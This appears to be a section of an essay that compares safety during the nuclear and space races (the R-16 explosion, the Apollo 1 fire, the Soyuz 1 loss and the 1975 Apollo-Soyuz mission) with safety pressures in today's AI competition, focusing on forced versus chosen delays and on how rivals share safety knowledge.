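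Safety knowledge is harder to separate from capability in AI than in nuclear weapons. A stronglink makes a bomb safer without making its explosion larger, so a government could share the general idea without losing much military advantage. Much AI safety research, by contrast, also makes models more useful. However, AI safety methods are often software, which a developer can publish and others can copy in days, while nuclear engineers had to rebuild each weapon to make it safer.

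Commercial competition can also both help and hinder safety. Private AI companies can lose customers after an accident, a pressure that neither the US Air Force nor the Soviet nuclear ministry faced. But they also compete for the same customers around the world, while most nuclear power stations sell electricity only in their own region. An operator in Ohio loses nothing by helping one in Ukraine, so nuclear operators could be more open with one another than OpenAI and DeepSeek can.

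## Safety in the race to the Moon

The Soviet Union put the first satellite into orbit in October 1957 and the first person, Yuri Gagarin, on 12 April 1961. Six weeks after Gagarin's flight, President Kennedy asked Congress to commit the United States to landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely to Earth before the end of the decade. Like the nuclear arms race, this contest sped up a dangerous technology, but fatal accidents also stopped each country's crewed flights for at least about 18 months. The Moon race can therefore help show how much safety work a delay allows, and whether it matters if the delay is chosen or forced by an accident.

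### How much rivalry sped up the programme

In 1959 NASA, the American space agency, expected to land people on the Moon after 1970, and President Eisenhower was unwilling to pay for it. After Kennedy set his deadline, Congress raised NASA's budget from just under $1 billion in 1961 to more than $5 billion in 1964. By 1966 the agency accounted for over 4 per cent of federal spending. Kennedy told NASA's head in 1962 that he was not that interested in space and that the point was to beat the Soviets. Two astronauts landed on 20 July 1969, probably years earlier than they would have without the rivalry.

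American spending in turn helped Soviet engineers ask for more money. According to Invention & Technology's *How The Soviets Didn’t Beat Us To The Moon*, Sergei Korolev, the leading Soviet spacecraft designer, presented his plans for a Moon landing to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, in June 1963. Khrushchev became less keen when he heard it would cost the equivalent of $40 billion. Korolev kept warning officials about Apollo, the American Moon programme, and in March 1964 Khrushchev promised to commit to a landing.

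The race also gave both governments a reason to keep crews alive, because a crew's death would be a public defeat. Competition gives an AI company a weaker incentive to make its models safe, because it can win customers with a model whose dangers appear only later.

### The explosion of October 1960

The worst accident of the period involved the R-16 missile, but many of the same organisations were building Vostok, the spacecraft that later carried Gagarin. According to *Challenge to Apollo* (2000), Asif Siddiqi's history of the Soviet space programme, published by NASA, the R-16 leaked propellant on the evening of 23 October, and the commission in charge ordered repairs while the missile was still full of fuel. The next day, half an hour before the planned launch, about 200 people were still near the pad when the second stage fired by itself and set off the fuel below it. The control system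 had no circuit to block a stray command. Siddiqi puts the death toll at 126, though other counts range from 78 to 165.

Several accounts blame haste. According to *Nedelin Disaster*, the missile's designer and Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who headed the commission and died in the fire, hoped to launch before the anniversary of the Bolshevik Revolution on 7 November. RussianSpaceWeb's *Nedelin's disaster* reports that eyewitnesses remembered the Kremlin calling at least twice on the day of the disaster to ask when the missile would fly. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Reveal Details of ’60 Launch-Pad Disaster* reported in 1989 that, according to a Soviet magazine, workers had ignored safety rules in their hurry. These accounts appeared long after the event, but they agree with one another. The need to keep people away from a fuelled missile was clear without new research.

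The next R-16 flew in early February 1961, just over three months after the accident. RussianSpaceWeb says that before then engineers upgraded the control system and a new commission chairman made people strictly and personally responsible for their work. The accident also interrupted work on Vostok for more than two weeks. Soviet leaders had approved a crewed flight for December 1960, but after the accident the earliest realistic date was late February.

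### A delay that NASA chose

In January 1961 an American Redstone rocket carrying a chimpanzee flew higher and farther than planned. Engineers corrected the fault, and Wernher von Braun, who led the rocket's development, insisted on another launch without a person on board, which went well in March. Siddiqi writes that the extra test delayed the first American crewed flight from 25 April to early May.

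Korolev had proposed launching a cosmonaut in late April, in time for the May Day holiday. Khrushchev feared a disaster so close to the holiday and told him to pick another date, and Korolev chose mid-April. Gagarin flew 23 days before the first American, Alan Shepard. By Siddiqi's dates, Gagarin would have been first even without von Braun's extra test. But Shepard believed he could have flown in March in place of the empty capsule. If he was right, the United States would have put the first person in space had it skipped the test, although Shepard's short flight did not go into orbit and would have been a smaller achievement than Gagarin's.

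### The Apollo 1 fire

On 27 January 1967 the astronauts Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee were rehearsing a countdown on the launch pad in Florida. NASA had not classified the test as hazardous because the rocket contained no fuel. But the cabin was full of pure oxygen at slightly above normal air pressure, in which nylon and many other materials burn fiercely. A fire started, probably from a spark in the wiring. The hatch opened inwards, and the pressure of the hot gas held it shut. All three men died before anyone could reach them.

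NASA's review board reported in April that it could not identify the exact source of the spark. It found poor wiring, too much flammable material and no adequate plan for an emergency. It also found signs of a rushed programme. The spacecraft had left the factory with 113 significant engineering changes unfinished, and engineers issued another 623 change orders after delivery.

People involved in the programme disagreed about how far the schedule was to blame for the fire. The flight director Gene Kranz later wrote that he and his colleagues had been too keen to keep to it. Frank Borman, an astronaut on the review board, told Congress that there had been a failure of imagination, because nobody had thought of a fire on the ground. A Senate committee blamed overconfidence. It concluded that the delays and overspending found in a late 1965 review of the spacecraft's manufacturer had not led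 to the fire.

Hurry is a poor explanation for the most dangerous decision, the use of pure oxygen. NASA had chosen it years earlier because a single-gas system was lighter and simpler, and earlier American spacecraft had flown with it without a fire. Hurry may better explain the poor condition of the wiring and why so few people questioned the test.

NASA did not fly another crew until 11 October 1968, more than 20 months after the fire. Engineers used the time to design a hatch that opened outwards within seconds. They also replaced flammable materials, protected the wiring and set fire to full-size models of the cabin to see how flames would spread. On the launch pad, the cabin now contained 40 per cent nitrogen, which made a fire much less likely to spread.

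The Moon landing probably slipped by much less than the 20 months that crews stayed on the ground. NASA's Moon rocket, the Saturn V, and its lunar lander were not ready when the fire happened, and work on both continued during the pause. The rocket first launched in November 1967, and an uncrewed lander followed in January 1968. NASA therefore gained a great deal of time for safety work with little delay to the overall schedule. Stopping one part of a programme, as AI developers did in 2026, may likewise delay the final result by much less than the length of the pause.

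### The loss of Soyuz 1

By April 1967, the Soviet Union had flown no cosmonauts for two years, while the United States had flown ten crews on its Gemini spacecraft. Korolev had died in 1966, and his successor, Vasily Mishin, planned to regain the lead by docking two Soyuz spacecraft in orbit and having two cosmonauts spacewalk from one to the other.

Testing had gone badly. According to Siddiqi, engineers found 2,123 defects in the first flight model and took four months to prepare it instead of the planned 30 days. Two of seven parachute drop tests failed. None of the three attempts to fly Soyuz without a crew was a success:

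| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| November 1966 | The spacecraft lost control and destroyed itself during its return |
| December 1966 | The escape rocket fired after an aborted launch and set the main rocket on fire, killing one person |
| February 1967 | The spacecraft landed with a hole in its base that would have killed a crew |

Most of the designers nevertheless recommended a crewed flight. Vladimir Komarov took off alone on 23 April. One solar panel failed to open, and the automatic systems for pointing the spacecraft malfunctioned, so the commission cancelled the second launch and Komarov manually steered Soyuz 1 into position for its return. The main parachute then stuck in its container, and the reserve parachute could not fill with air. Komarov died when the capsule hit the ground at about 144 kilometres an hour.

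The official investigators concluded that the difference in air pressure had jammed the parachute against the walls of its container, a problem that had not shown up in four drop tests. Siddiqi thinks an unofficial explanation is more likely. In this account, technicians baked a protective coating onto the spacecraft, apparently with the parachute containers uncovered, and some of the coating left a rough surface inside the containers. The workers who knew about it kept quiet to avoid blame. If this is right, the investigators missed the real cause. Their redesign, a larger, cone-shaped container with polished walls, would have helped in either case.

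Sources also disagree about political pressure. A Soviet engineer who later emigrated wrote that the Communist Party had ordered the launch despite known faults, and repeated a rumour that Mishin had objected. Mishin said in 1990 that officials always hurried him, but denied that deadlines had led his colleagues to make mistakes. Siddiqi finds implicit pressure a more convincing explanation than a direct order. Managers feared for their jobs when leaders complained about the lack of Soviet successes, and learned to accept high risks. A government can therefore cause haste without telling anyone to skip a test, which makes its influence hard for investigators to prove.

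Soviet crews did not fly again for 18 months. In that time, engineers changed the parachute system and flew several uncrewed Soyuz spacecraft, including two that docked automatically in October 1967.

### What each side knew about the other's accidents

Both governments kept quiet about Soviet accidents. The Soviet government said Nedelin had died in a plane crash and stuck to this story until 1989. American intelligence officers had satellite photographs of the burnt launch pad, according to Encyclopedia Astronautica, but did not publish what they knew.

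The Soviet Union also concealed the death of Valentin Bondarenko, a 24-year-old cosmonaut trainee, until the 1980s. In March 1961 he was near the end of a long isolation test in a low-pressure chamber with oxygen-rich air. He threw away a piece of alcohol-soaked cotton, which landed on a hot plate and started a fire. Rescuers could not open the door quickly because of the pressure difference. The Apollo fire had the same combination of extra oxygen, flammable material and a door that people could not open in time.

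Some writers on the space race suggest that news of Bondarenko's death could have saved the Apollo crew. Others doubt it, because the Americans already had their own warnings. Fires broke out in oxygen-filled chambers at US military laboratories in 1962, and in 1965 a fire in an oxygen-enriched chamber killed two Navy divers. In September 1966 an executive at General Electric wrote to NASA's manager for the Apollo spacecraft about the danger of a cabin fire. The manager recognised the problem but thought the safety margin was large enough. Four days after the Apollo fire, two American airmen died in another oxygen-filled chamber in Texas.

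The sceptics have the better case. A cosmonaut's death might have influenced NASA more than a small laboratory fire, but NASA had not changed the design even after two Americans died in similar conditions. Soviet secrecy removed one more chance to notice the danger, but the main failure was that NASA did not act on what Americans already knew.

Soviet officials, by contrast, had access to NASA's findings on the Apollo fire, which were published about two weeks before Soyuz 1 took off. The lesson about haste applied to Soyuz, although the technical lessons hardly did because Soyuz used ordinary air. General Nikolai Kamanin, who oversaw cosmonaut training, had already implied in a March 1967 radio interview that unnecessary haste had killed the Apollo astronauts, and that the Soviet programme was free of it. A week before the launch, he wrote in his diary that he was not fully confident of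 success, but saw no strong enough reason to object.

### Comparing forced and chosen delays

| Delay | Length | Safety work | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra Redstone test, 1961 | About 10 days | One flight to check a corrected rocket | One rocket |
| R-16 explosion, 1960 | Just over 3 months | Control system upgrade and stricter responsibility | About 126 lives |
| Apollo 1 fire, 1967 | 20 months | New hatch, safer materials, wiring and cabin air | Three lives |
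| Loss of Soyuz 1, 1967 | 18 months | New parachute container and more uncrewed flights | One life |

The accidents led to far more safety work than the delay von Braun chose, partly because they caused longer delays. The accidents also made people willing to reconsider decisions they had long regarded as settled, such as using pure oxygen on the launch pad. A chosen delay does much less harm, but engineers tend to use it to work on problems they already recognise. The first crewed Apollo flight had already slipped from late 1966 to February 1967, and nobody used the extra months to make the cabin safe from fire.

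Choosing to delay the crewed Soyuz flight might have saved Komarov's life. If Mishin had launched the same spacecraft without him, its parachute would probably still have jammed, and engineers could have learned about the fault from an empty capsule. But with the automatic systems failing and no pilot to take over, the spacecraft might never have returned, and the fault could have gone undiscovered.

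Even a long forced delay can leave a related danger in place. After the February 1967 test, engineers closed the hole in the base of Soyuz, but cosmonauts still returned without spacesuits, which could have protected them from an air leak. In June 1971 a valve on Soyuz 11 opened too early, the cabin lost its air, and the three crew members died. The Soviet Union then stopped crewed flights for 27 months and cut the crew to two so that both could wear suits.

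A cautious country could also lose the race. In late 1968 Soviet officials kept cosmonauts off Zond, a spacecraft designed to carry people around the Moon, because its test flights kept failing. One lost its air and crashed in November. A month later, three Americans flew around the Moon in Apollo 8. NASA had changed the mission's plan partly because the lunar lander was late and partly because of intelligence that the Soviets might go first. Apollo 8 was only the second crewed Apollo flight and the first to carry people on a Saturn V, so NASA was again taking risks partly because of the rivalry, less than two years after the Apollo 1 fire.

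### The joint mission of 1975

The two countries started sharing detailed safety information when their crews had to enter each other's spacecraft. In May 1972, President Nixon and Soviet Premier Alexei Kosygin signed an agreement that led to the docking of an Apollo and a Soyuz in July 1975. Konstantin Bushuyev, one of the two engineers who had led the analysis before the Soyuz 1 flight, directed the Soviet technical work.

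Apollo used pure oxygen in space at about a third of normal air pressure, while Soyuz used ordinary air at normal pressure. A cosmonaut who moved straight into Apollo could have suffered decompression sickness, as divers do when they surface too quickly. Engineers built a connecting module where crews could adjust. The Soviets lowered the pressure in Soyuz to shorten the wait and made less flammable suits for the cosmonauts who would enter Apollo's oxygen. The two sides exchanged reports on hazards such as fire and loss of pressure, and Soviet engineers explained how the Soyuz 11 crew had died. The Soviet Union tested its modified spacecraft in two uncrewed flights and a crewed rehearsal, a much more cautious approach than it took in 1967.

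By then relations had improved and the Americans had already won the race to the Moon, so neither side gave up a chance to get there first by cooperating. But NASA needed to know that its astronauts would be safe inside Soyuz, and a general wish for cooperation would hardly have required so much detail. American companies that build products on Chinese open-weight models have a similar, if weaker, reason to ask how the developers tested those models.

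The openness covered only technology that the crews would share. The Soviet Union's Moon rocket failed in all four launches, the last six months after the agreement, and Moscow kept those failures secret until the late 1980s.
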